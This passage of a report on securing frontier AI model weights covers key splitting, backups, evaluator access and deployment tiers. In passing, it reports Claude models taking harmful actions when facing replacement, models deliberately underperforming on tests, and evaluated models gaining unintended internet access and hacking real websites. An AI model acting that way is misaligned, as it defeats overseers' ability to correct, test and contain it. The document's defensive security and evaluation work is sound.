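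Splitting the key reduces the risks of both loss and theft. In a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, the developer treats the key as a number and marks it on the vertical axis of a graph. The developer then draws a line with a random slope through that mark and gives each of three holders one point on the line. If the key is 7 and the slope is 3, the points are (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two holders can redraw the line and read the key where it crosses the axis. One holder alone learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so one point doesn't narrow the range of possible keys.

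If each share has a 1 percent yearly risk of theft, the chance that thieves get at least two of the three is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03 percent. The chance of losing at least two is the same.

| How the developer keeps the key | Thefts that expose it | Losses that destroy it | Yearly theft risk | Yearly loss risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One copy | 1 | 1 | 1% | 1% |
| Three full copies | 1 | 3 | 3% | 0.0001% |
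| Split, any two of three | 2 | 2 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| Split, any three of five | 3 | 3 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| Split, all three needed | 3 | 1 | 0.0001% | 3% |

A patient thief can collect shares over several years. If nobody replaces the shares for ten years, the chance that thieves have two of the three rises to 2.6 percent. The developer can reduce this risk by drawing a new line through the same key every year and having the holders destroy their old points. Two points from different years can't be combined to recover the key, so the ten-year risk stays at about 0.3 percent.

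These figures assume that each share is lost or stolen independently of the others, which is often untrue. Three holders in one office can lose their shares in the same fire, and a court can order every holder in one country to hand them over. If the shares are in three security modules of the same make, one flaw may expose them all. Even a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an event that exposes every share would raise the theft risk to 0.13 percent, more than four times the calculated figure. The holders should therefore work at different sites, report to different managers and use different equipment. The computer that combines the shares holds the whole key, so it has to be offline and trustworthy.

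RAND's ban on recovering keys at Security Level 5 (SL5) appears to rule out even a backup key split into parts, so a developer at that level would have to accept a higher risk of losing the model.

### What to save, and how to check it

Running the model again requires not just the weights but also the code that defines the network, the configuration (such as the number and size of the layers) and the tokenizer, which turns text into numbered tokens. With the wrong tokenizer, the model receives the wrong numbers and writes nonsense. The developer should also back up the exact versions of the serving software, the safety classifiers and their settings, and a few hundred test prompts with the model's recorded answers. Accelerators may change completely within ten years, so it is worth including a slow, simple version of the code that runs on ordinary processors.

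The hypothetical developer would save both the 4 TB version of its weights, which is better for further training, and the 2 TB version it serves. Together, these 6 TB fit on one tape cartridge. At least one copy should be offline, because an intruder with administrator rights can delete every backup on the network.

A yearly drill shows whether the backup works. Two holders fetch a copy, check its digital fingerprint, rebuild the key on an isolated machine, load the model and check that its answers to the test prompts match the recorded ones. Two drills with different pairs of holders test all three shares. Each drill puts an unencrypted copy of the model on the machine for a few hours, so the machine needs the same protection as the original and a thorough wipe afterwards.

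Two layers of encryption make keys easier to replace. One key encrypts the weights, and a second key, split among the holders, encrypts the first. To replace the second key, the developer re-encrypts only the 32-byte first key instead of 6 TB of weights. But if the first key may have leaked, the developer has to re-encrypt the whole archive, and a thief who has both the leaked key and a copy of the old archive can still decrypt it.

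Deleting an archive by destroying its key takes more care once the key is split. All three holders should destroy their shares in front of a witness, since any two surviving shares could still rebuild the key. Earlier versions of the second key must also be destroyed, because an old tape may contain the first key encrypted under one of them. Wiping the tapes as well protects against a secretly copied share.

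### Promises to keep retired models

Some developers have given up the option of deleting certain models. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists.

Anthropic gave four reasons. In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable, and researchers can still learn from old models. Most speculatively, models might have morally relevant preferences about their own retirement.

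The company called this a "small and low-cost first step", and the storage is cheap. If the hypothetical developer kept 19 retired models at 6 TB each, they would fit on seven 18 TB tapes. Most of the cost comes from looking after the keys for decades. If the company fails, the preserved weights could go to a buyer or creditor who might have no interest in protecting them. The developer should decide in advance whether the key holders would then destroy their shares or pass them to a named successor.

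In February 2026, Anthropic went further for Claude Opus 3, which it had retired on January 5. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that paying users can still use the model and that others can request access through the API. Anthropic did not promise this for other models, because the cost of serving models grows roughly in line with their number. Continued service also adds a security risk, because it keeps the weights unencrypted in accelerator memory.

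A model's retirement date may differ between platforms. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, Amazon sets its own retirement dates for Claude on Bedrock, as does Google for the version it manages. The developer's inventory therefore has to list a retired model until the last partner has removed it.

The blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that Anthropic's 2025 promise to preserve model weights went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Some developers preserve old models by publishing them, as xAI did with Grok-1 in 2024, because thousands of people then keep copies. Others think storage is not enough. *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (Starlight, 2026) argues that many older Claude models are strongly averse to being withdrawn from service, and that withdrawing them may damage how later models relate to their developers.

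### How much protection an old model needs

Downloadable models have recently trailed the best closed ones by about four months on average, so a model retired after two years may be no more capable than what anyone can download. Amodei (2026), in *Our position on open-weights models*, calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. By that standard, safety is no longer a reason to guard an old model once public models match its dangerous capabilities, though the developer may still have commercial reasons to do so.

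New training methods can make an old model more capable than it was when the developer last tested it. A thief would get the expensive pre-training already done and could add newer post-training techniques or agent software. But the thief could apply the same techniques to a downloadable model, so an old model needs extra protection only where it has something that public models lack, such as greater size or knowledge of virology that open developers filtered out of their data. Its weights may also reveal confidential training examples, or help an attacker find prompts that get past the safeguards of a newer model in the same family.

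The developer should test its archived models for dangerous skills about once a year, using current tools and some fine-tuning, and compare the results with those of the best downloadable models. It should relax protection only after such a test.

### Quantum computers and the archive's key

A thief who can't decrypt a stolen archive today can keep it and wait for better methods. Operators usually encrypt the weights with a symmetric cipher such as AES, which uses the same secret key to encrypt and decrypt. A machine that sends this key to another often protects the key with a public-key method, such as RSA or elliptic curves, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the recipient can decrypt it.

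A large enough quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, explains that this doesn't apply to AES, and that it is a common misconception that quantum computers halve the strength of AES keys. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard, but it doesn't affect any system in use.

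The risk therefore lies mostly in how the key is sent. In the confidential inference design described earlier, the weights' key is encrypted with a public-key method and sent in a message through the cloud host. A host that records this message and copies the encrypted weights could decrypt both years later if somebody breaks that method. Upgrading the method protects only future messages. An offline archive can avoid this problem if the developer creates the AES key on an isolated machine and hands out the shares in person. No computer, even a quantum one, can work out the key from one share.

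Developers can't hand-deliver a key every time a server restarts, so they need public-key methods that resist quantum computers. NIST has approved ML-KEM for exchanging keys and ML-DSA for signatures. Both rely on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions.

In November 2026, Anthropic shared a new quantum attack on some lattice problems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG)'s *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is nowhere near practical. Even against the smallest versions of NIST's two lattice-based standards, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, vastly more than earlier attacks. The attack gains its advantage as the components of the lattice grow, but the standards keep each component at a fixed size and add more of them for extra security.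 CIRG expects the attack to improve, but whether improvements will make the standards easier to break is an open question. The group recommends continuing the move to post-quantum methods at the highest security level each application can support. It also encourages hybrids that combine methods with different mathematical foundations, and systems that can replace a broken method quickly. On December 3, NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards and urged organizations to speed up their transition.

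A separate set of unpublished findings may be more urgent. On December 2, the US government bodies ONCD, NSA, and CISA announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that NIST's stated confidence seems to concern only the published lattice research. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed that they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some internet cryptography, and said that these do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards.

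None of them named the affected methods. *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (Valsorda, 2026) infers from the NSA's list of methods to look for that the common 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than experts thought, and that the attack works on ordinary computers. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026) draws a similar conclusion about some elliptic curves, and adds that the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA suggests there has been no progress in breaking it.

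The date when encryption is broken matters more for weights than for most state secrets, because a model's lead over public ones may last only months. The NSA, as SMBlog notes, has secrets it wants to keep for 75 years or more. If a quantum computer opens a stolen archive in 2040, the model inside will be obsolete. If an attack using ordinary computers becomes practical next year, recorded transfers of this year's model could still be valuable. The developer should therefore start by moving the connections that carry weights and keys between sites to quantum-resistant encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. The deadline for US federal agencies is 2030, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026).

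### When the attacker wants the model gone

Some attackers want to deprive a developer of its model, either to demand a ransom or to help a rival. If a criminal encrypts or erases every live copy, a developer with a tested offline backup has little reason to pay. The backup does not protect against a threat to publish stolen weights, and paying gives the developer no proof that the thief has deleted them.

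A more patient saboteur could make a small change to the model and wait until the altered version has replaced every good backup. The developer should therefore keep several generations of backups, as with training checkpoints, but on media that nobody can overwrite. It should also keep a printed list of the backups' fingerprints in a safe, because somebody may learn to forge today's digital signatures before the developer needs the archive.

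The key that decrypts the backups is an easier target than the weights. If it is split into three shares and any two can rebuild it, destroying two makes every backup useless, and two disgruntled holders could withhold theirs and demand money. If it is split into five shares and any three can rebuild it, it takes three people to do either.

An attacker could also erase the live weights so that the developer rushes to unlock its archive on machines the attacker still controls, and then steal the archived copy. The developer should restore the model only to servers it has rebuilt from scratch. Spare serving capacity doesn't help if the weights are gone from every site. Sending the weights to a region takes less than half an hour on a fast line, but rebuilding servers and bringing two key holders together may take a day or more. The developer should decide in advance how long an outage it will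 accept, because customers will press it to skip those steps.

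## Giving partners, testers and evaluators access before release

Outside users work with a new model weeks or months before its launch. Some customers get early access so that they can protect everyone else. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) explains that in April 2026 only certain customers could use Claude Mythos Preview, in a limited research preview. According to the law firm CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, Anthropic formed Project Glasswing so that technology and security companies could use this early access to fix software vulnerabilities as soon as possible.

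Contractors at data-labelling companies rate a model's answers during post-training, so they use unfinished versions of it. Red teams attack its safeguards. Government institutes and independent evaluators test it for dangerous skills. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI says it gave such testers early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

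Partners, testers and evaluators all need to use the model, but hardly any of them need its weights. Cloud partners are the exception, because their machines have to run the model on launch day.

### Forms of access, from least to most exposure of the weights

| Form of access | What an evaluator can learn | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | Obvious dangerous skills, ways around the safeguards | An account or key, the model's answers |
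| Interface without safeguards | What the model can do when it doesn't refuse | Dangerous answers, reasoning that helps a rival imitate the model |
| Fine-tuning or internal activations | Hidden skills, signs of deception | Details of the architecture, a small part of the weights, methods for removing safeguards |
| Work in the developer's offices | Whether the company's own safety claims hold up | Training methods, source code, security plans |
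| Transfer of the weights | Anything the evaluator has time to test | The whole model |

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that cybersecurity and biosafety testers tried models with and without safety measures, because refusals can hide a model's skills. Several organizations could also read the model's raw reasoning, which can reveal that it is underperforming on purpose. Such access exposes no more of the weights than an ordinary account does, but a stolen tester login is much more dangerous than a stolen ordinary one.

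*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that token probabilities can reveal parts of a model's design. The last layer of a language model turns a list of internal numbers into one score per possible token. If the list has 16,000 numbers, the scores can vary in only 16,000 independent ways, however many tokens there are. Someone who collects enough complete sets of scores can therefore find the length of the list and then work out much of the layer. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that layer would have 1.6 billion weights, or 0.08 percent of the invented developer's model. The other weights stay on the developer's servers, as do those of any version an evaluator fine-tunes through the interface.

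Working on site can make a given test safer because the developer owns the laptops and the network. On-site access still ranks high for risk because visitors also see documents and talk to staff, and those with accounts like an employee's may be able to request access to the weights.

There are few good reasons to transfer the weights themselves. One is to run a test whose questions are more secret than the model, such as a test of nuclear weapons knowledge. The developer then has to send the weights to the classified site that holds the questions, under the rules for such sites.

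Evaluators usually lack time. According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. But Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests or rerun failed ones.

Charnock and colleagues think frontier developers could already offer fine-tuning, token probabilities and substantial background information without much security risk. That seems right about the risk to the weights, but it is less clear for the risk of leaking a working method of removing the safeguards, because such a method is short enough to send in an email.

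### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR would have "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

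METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first result, came three weeks later. It states its main conclusions openly, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other developers. Embedded evaluators evidently learn things a competitor would want, even if they never access the weights. Any of the six who can request access to the weight files would also be among the "sophisticated insiders" whom Anthropic's security commitments have excluded from the threats they cover.

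OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is limited. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks on OpenAI's devices with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models, though the full findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert their developers' controls.

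METR's access to OpenAI's model checkpoints consists of sending them prompts. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's terms, which refer to "sampling relevant checkpoints". OpenAI's list of what assessors may receive says only "model checkpoints", which could suggest weight files. Goodfire comes closer to the weights because it will use its own platform to analyze the models' internals. In January, Charnock and colleagues wrote that outside evaluators had not yet tried full access of this kind on a closed model. If Goodfire's software runs beside the weights, OpenAI has to review it as strictly as its own code.

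Many safety researchers think the program falls far short of the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's. Narrow access leaves less to guard, but protecting the weights doesn't require most of these limits. A ban on publishing results about internal models, for instance, protects commercial plans and reputations.

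Pre-release tests can also miss models that are never released. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's internal "Model 2", somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, had not been through the full set of pre-deployment tests. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) addressed this gap. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning.

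### Government institutes

Anthropic's *Voluntary commitments* lists the UK institute and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), among the company's outside testers. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI have given both organizations several versions of their safety classifiers, along with classifier scores, design details and known weaknesses.

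Developers provide such access voluntarily. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic did not give AISI the model before its September 1 launch, though similar US organizations got it. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out. The company gave no reason, and it gave the EU's cybersecurity agency the older Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes fears in Britain that only Washington will get to review frontier models. Weight security would be a weak reason to leave out an institute that tests through an interface, because this kind of access adds a few accounts but no copies of the weights.

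As far as the published terms show, none of these arrangements, with evaluators or with institutes, hands weights to an outsider.

### The Mythos Preview incident

In April 2026, labelling contractors became troublesome early users of Mythos Preview when they obtained an API key and used it to reach the model. The Next Web, citing Anthropic's August risk report, says that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip after the route had been open for several weeks, and that the model was running without the classifiers that block questions about biological weapons. The contractors could use the model but never had its weights, so once Anthropic closed the route, they were left with only the answers they had saved, if any.

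The vendors, not Anthropic, had vetted the people with access to Anthropic's feedback platforms. Anthropic concedes that before April a malicious person could probably have got a job at one of the vendors. It had not considered the platforms as a source of risk in its February risk report.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent through the platforms while the biology filters were off. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 from red-teaming and 62 from other use. Staff read all 62 of the last group and 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. This is reassuring about the platforms' ordinary users, but less so about anyone who used a stolen key to bypass the platforms.

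A developer can make a contractor platform's access key nearly useless to a thief by restricting it to the platform's own servers and the assigned model, and by having it expire after a few hours. Contractors who compare the tone of two answers don't need the strongest model.

### Getting the weights to partners before launch day

Suppose the invented developer wants a new model to go live in all 20 regions at 9 a.m. Each region has 1,000 servers, and each server needs 1 TB of weights. If all the servers in a region read from one store that delivers 100 GB a second, loading takes almost three hours. The weights therefore have to be on the servers' own disks before the launch. Those servers belong to other companies, and at that point nobody outside the developer has seen the model.

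The developer can send the model early in encrypted form and hold back the keys:

1. A week before launch, the developer encrypts the 2 TB file under a different key for each region and signs each version. It gives the files a codename and pads them with meaningless data, because the size of a weight file gives away the approximate number of parameters.
2. The servers copy the encrypted files to their disks and check their digital fingerprints, which confirms that they arrived intact without anyone decrypting them.
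3. The partners rehearse with a dummy model of the same shape, filled with random numbers. It needs the same memory and runs at about the same speed, so it tests everything except whether the answers make sense.
4. The day before launch, the developer releases one region's key to a single replica whose servers have passed attestation, and runs its test prompts there. Partners that want to try the real model earlier can send requests to the developer's own machines.
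5. On the morning of the launch, two custodians allow the key service to release the remaining keys, one region after another.
6. Once the model is running everywhere, the developer replaces the stored files with copies under new keys and destroys the launch keys.

The key service needs its own rehearsal. If all 20,000 servers request a key within ten minutes, the service gets 33 requests a second, a thousand times its usual rate. If the service fails, engineers will be under great pressure to send out the keys some other way.

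While partners hold the encrypted weights in the week before launch, a thief who has copied a file needs only its 32-byte key to read it, and no egress limit can stop 32 bytes from leaving. Giving each region its own key doesn't prevent this theft, since each region's file contains the whole model, but it lets the developer replace a suspect key without delaying the launch in other regions. A short staging period gives thieves less time. If the developer cancels the launch, it can destroy the keys without waiting for partners to delete the staged copies.

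### A three-week evaluation from start to finish

Suppose the developer considers a model too good at breaking into computer networks for general release. The developer is thinking of offering it to a few security companies, and asks an outside team to test it first.

**Scoping.** The team has to find out how far the model can get into a realistic company network without help, and whether a determined customer could get around the planned safeguards. The first task requires a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and access to its raw reasoning. The second requires the ordinary interface and the classifiers' scores. Neither requires the weights, so the agreement excludes access to them. The agreement also lists the five evaluators, the permitted grounds for redaction and the person who settles disputes.

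Three weeks is 15 business days, five fewer than the EU code suggests. The team can save time by building and debugging its tests on an older public model before the three weeks begin. If the developer has signed the code, it should probably allow the extra week.

**Setting up.** The developer reserves one replica for the test and keeps the model version unchanged, so that results from the first and last days are comparable. Each evaluator gets a company laptop and a personal account that works only in one room and expires on the last evening of the test.

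One replica produces about 100 million tokens a day, or 200 MB of text. If the developer caps outgoing data at that amount, at most 4.2 GB can leave in 21 days, while stealing even a 200 GB version of the weights would take 1,000 days. The transcripts are a greater concern because they could contain two billion tokens of unrestricted output, including working attacks, and would be excellent for distillation. They should therefore stay on site, and the evaluators should take away only scores and examples that both sides have checked.

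Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that saw them could train its next model on them. OpenAI has offered some testers zero data retention, which means it keeps no record of their use, but then it can't investigate misuse. The two sides could instead keep an encrypted log that neither can open alone.

The evaluator also has to prevent leaks among its own staff. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

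On the first day of testing, the team confirms that the practice network has no route to the internet. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that models in one of Anthropic's evaluations had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents, which the company discovered only in a later review. The team then runs its prepared tests and spends the second week on longer attacks by AI agents.

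On the ninth working day, the model does suspiciously badly on a task that should be easy. The evaluators ask to fine-tune it on similar tasks to see whether it was deliberately underperforming. The developer allows this only through the interface. The evaluators upload their examples and get the name of a new version to query, which expires on the same date as the rest of their access. They spend the last week repeating the important tests and attacking the safeguards.

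**Revocation.** When the accounts expire, the developer collects the laptops and stops any agents still running. Someone who did not set up the access then tries every account, key and open session, including any the agents created, and confirms that none works. The developer deletes the fine-tuned version, wipes the replica and updates its inventory. It archives one encrypted copy of the tested version in case the team has to repeat a test because someone disputes a result.

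The evaluators still have a report to write. They can read their transcripts on site for another month, without access to the model.

Evaluators still remember what they learned about a model after the developer ends their access. Charnock and colleagues point out that people who test models for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. OpenAI's protocols for embedded assessors include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Sample contract terms that OpenAI published in 2025 lift the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets. Two years is probably long enough to protect information about the model's general abilities, which downloadable models may have matched by then, but a flaw in its safeguards could still be exploitable in its successors.

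## Deciding where each model may run, and testing the result

Once the evaluators have reported, the developer must decide where the new model may run. Most protections work better with fewer copies and less traffic, but selling a model widely requires more of both. A developer can resolve this conflict in several ways, and the choice can vary by model.

### Five ways to combine protection with sales

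The simplest rule is to protect every copy of every model at the highest level the developer can reach. Nobody then has to judge how dangerous a model is, and no copy is deliberately left easier to steal. The drawback is that very strong protection can delay development and limit deployment. Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, explains in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he saw no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers within about two years without pausing development, potentially for years, or deploying models only in very limited settings. The rule also wastes effort on small models that are no better than freely available ones.

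A developer can instead set tiers by capability. The draft SL5 standard does this by letting lower-risk models run outside Weight Enclaves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends only precautions against opportunistic theft for models that help people with basic training make known types of chemical or biological weapons. It recommends roughly SL4 security for models that can replace the rare experts needed for new weapons or that can dramatically accelerate AI research.

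It is hard to tell which side of the line a model is on. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a doubling of the pace of progress, and in August the company put the acceleration below a factor of two. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the evaluator METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the July models had already crossed the threshold. A developer also has a motive to find that a model hasn't crossed a threshold when crossing it would be burdensome. Karnofsky felt "an enormous amount of pressure" of this kind under the old policy, though he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

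Keeping the strongest model for internal use removes the public interface, most of the outgoing traffic and any chance of outside distillation. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic staff use "Model 2" heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data, and in August the company had no plans to release it. A developer that keeps a model internal gives up sales, and outsiders can't examine or benefit from the model. Axios quotes a commentator who expected Anthropic to reach human-level AI first if it kept going internally while its rivals held back.

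Delaying a model's wide release gives defenders a head start. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* dates the limited release of Mythos Preview to April 7, 2026, nine weeks before Fable 5 reached the public. The essay *Beware delaying public deployment* raises the possibility that a developer should never release a model more capable than those already public, and should keep a large gap between its internal and public models. It also gives a reason against delay, which is that society's general readiness may matter more than specific defenses if the worst dangers come from technologies that future AI invents. For weight security, a delay mainly gives the developer time to prepare the sites. A thief can still steal the model during the delay, and after launch the model runs in as many places as it would have without one.

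The last option is to sell widely and accept that a capable state could steal the model. This is reasonable for a model whose abilities will soon be freely available. It also leaves money and staff for other security work. Karnofsky considers Anthropic's egress controls a pretty good bet, but worries that the focus on weights led the company to neglect many small, general improvements. Anthropic now aims to make a strong majority of those improvements by July 2027. The objection to selling widely is that the developer keeps the revenue while other people bear much of the harm from a theft, and every competitor can use the same excuse.

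Some critics think restriction itself is the greater danger. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that limited releases and export controls concentrate power in a few companies and US agencies, and draw money away from patching software. It cites an estimate that open models trail the frontier by six to nine months, so restrictions delay access only briefly. It accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for Mythos.

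This criticism applies to limits on who can use a model, which weight security doesn't always require. Millions of people can query a model whose weights no outsider can copy. Wide access and weight security conflict when the only sites secure enough for a model can serve just a few customers, or none. In that case the developer should at least let outside evaluators use the model and say what evidence would lead it to widen access.

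### How Anthropic's policy on SL4 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Readers generally understood the policy's higher levels to require protection against state-backed thieves. On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 changed RAND's SL4 from Anthropic's own commitment to a recommendation for the whole industry. The company still commits to its existing ASL-3 protections.

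Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons in its announcement. Tests were too ambiguous to show clearly when a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the public case for action. The political climate had turned against regulation. The higher requirements would also be very hard for one company to meet alone, and Anthropic cited RAND's 2024 judgment that SL5 was "currently not possible". In the policy, Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research.

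Williams and Freund assessed the change for the research organization GovAI in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, though the views are their own. They conclude that Anthropic weakened its future security commitments but lowered none of its existing protections. A footnote in the old policy already allowed Anthropic to relax its commitments if competitors didn't take similar measures. Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards that it could loosen, and now starts from weaker ones that it will tighten if others do or if it has a clear lead.

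Williams and Freund were first critical, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They became more positive after studying the new risk reports and security goals, and think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic largely evaluates itself. Self-evaluation seems a more serious problem for security than for other risks, because Anthropic redacts much of the detail an outsider would need to check its work.

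On November 10, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the automated research threshold in its new policy, based on what it expects from future models. That is one of the thresholds at which Anthropic recommends SL4 for the industry. According to Zinner, the company said it was still evaluating the implications.

On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay was mainly meant to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) reports that Anthropic also held back some public releases until its misuse filters improved, and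 limited one model's internal use while it strengthened monitoring. Evidently, a company can pause training without having promised to. But Anthropic hasn't said what security level it expects to reach by January, so outsiders can't tell whether six weeks is enough.

Switching to SL5 would be a much larger step. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to be able to do it within six months of deciding to, and the Institute for Security and Technology gives three to six months. Either timeline is realistic only for a developer that ordered suitable buildings and chips years earlier. The institute thinks that, on the default path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

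### A decision for three models

Suppose the invented developer now has three models. The research model is an unreleased model with 4 trillion parameters. The flagship is the 2 TB model that handles nearly all the fleet's traffic, and the small model is a 100 GB version distilled from it. Tests show that the research model can greatly speed up AI research. The flagship falls below the thresholds for SL4, and the small model has no dangerous skill that downloadable models lack.

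| | Research model | Flagship | Small model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 2,000 staff and their AI agents | Paying customers | Anyone |
| Sites | One hardened hall at the training site | 20 cloud regions | Cloud regions and customers' buildings |
| Security aim | SL4, then SL5 | SL3 | SL2 |
| Egress limit | 5 GB a day | 15 GB a day per region | None, only alarms |
| Minimum time to steal a version a tenth the size | 80 days | 13 days from one region, 16 hours from all | Minutes |
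| Who can copy the weights | Two of six custodians, acting together | At most 20 people, with a second person's approval | Release engineers |
| Derived versions | Stay in the hall unless tests clear them | Same rules as the original, with separate keys for adapters | Few restrictions |

The research model's limit assumes that staff and agents receive 20 billion tokens a day, which is 40 GB of text, or about 4 GB after compression. If agents increased this traffic tenfold, the developer would need a cap of about 50 GB a day, and the minimum time to copy out the weights would fall to eight days, so internal use needs a budget too. A 100 GB model distilled from the research model would take 20 days to transfer under the original cap. The developer should therefore move it on an encrypted drive after testing, with two custodians' approval.

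The small model needs its own servers and its own network connection. If it shared a connection with the flagship, an intruder could send the flagship's weights out through the small model's uncapped traffic.

To compare costs, assume that the flagship earns $20 billion a year and that selling the research model would add $500 million a month.

| Choice | Yearly cost |
|---|---|
| Keep the research model internal | $6 billion in lost sales |
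| Do research on it behind an air gap, if that slows work by 10 percent | About six weeks of progress |
| Protect the flagship in its 20 regions | About $140 million for 8,000 extra accelerators |
| Move the flagship to three hardened sites, if a tenth of its revenue disappears | About $3.25 billion |

Keeping the research model off the market costs the most revenue, and the air gap slows work the most. A nine-week delay before release, like the one between Mythos Preview and Fable 5, would cost only about $1 billion, but the model would then have to run in the flagship's 20 regions, which can't provide SL4. So the developer should keep the model internal for now and review the decision every three months, because it keeps losing sales while public models catch up.

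About 5,000 of the 8,000 extra accelerators for the flagship's regions make up for the 3 percent slowdown measured on recent chips, and the other 3,000 compress and check the answers. At the older H100's 21 percent slowdown, the 5,000 would become 34,000. The total would then cost about $650 million a year at $2 an hour for each accelerator, still far less than moving the flagship. The cheaper choice leaves a gap, since SL3 isn't meant to stop a leading state. If a later test puts the flagship above an SL4 threshold, the developer will have to move it or accept that risk openly. It should reserve the land and electricity for the hardened sites before then.

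### Tests that could prove the arrangement wrong

The developer should write down what counts as failure before each test, because afterwards almost any result can look acceptable.

| Test | Failure |
|---|---|
| Smuggling out dummy weights | More data leaves than the cap allows, or the affected sites are still connected after eight hours |
| Searching for unlisted copies | Any real copy turns up with weaker protection than its tier requires |
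| Checking attestation records | Any key release lacks an approved program, a listed chip or a planned start |
| Treating a cloud host as hostile | The testers read the dummy weights, or the developer can't cut off the host within a day |

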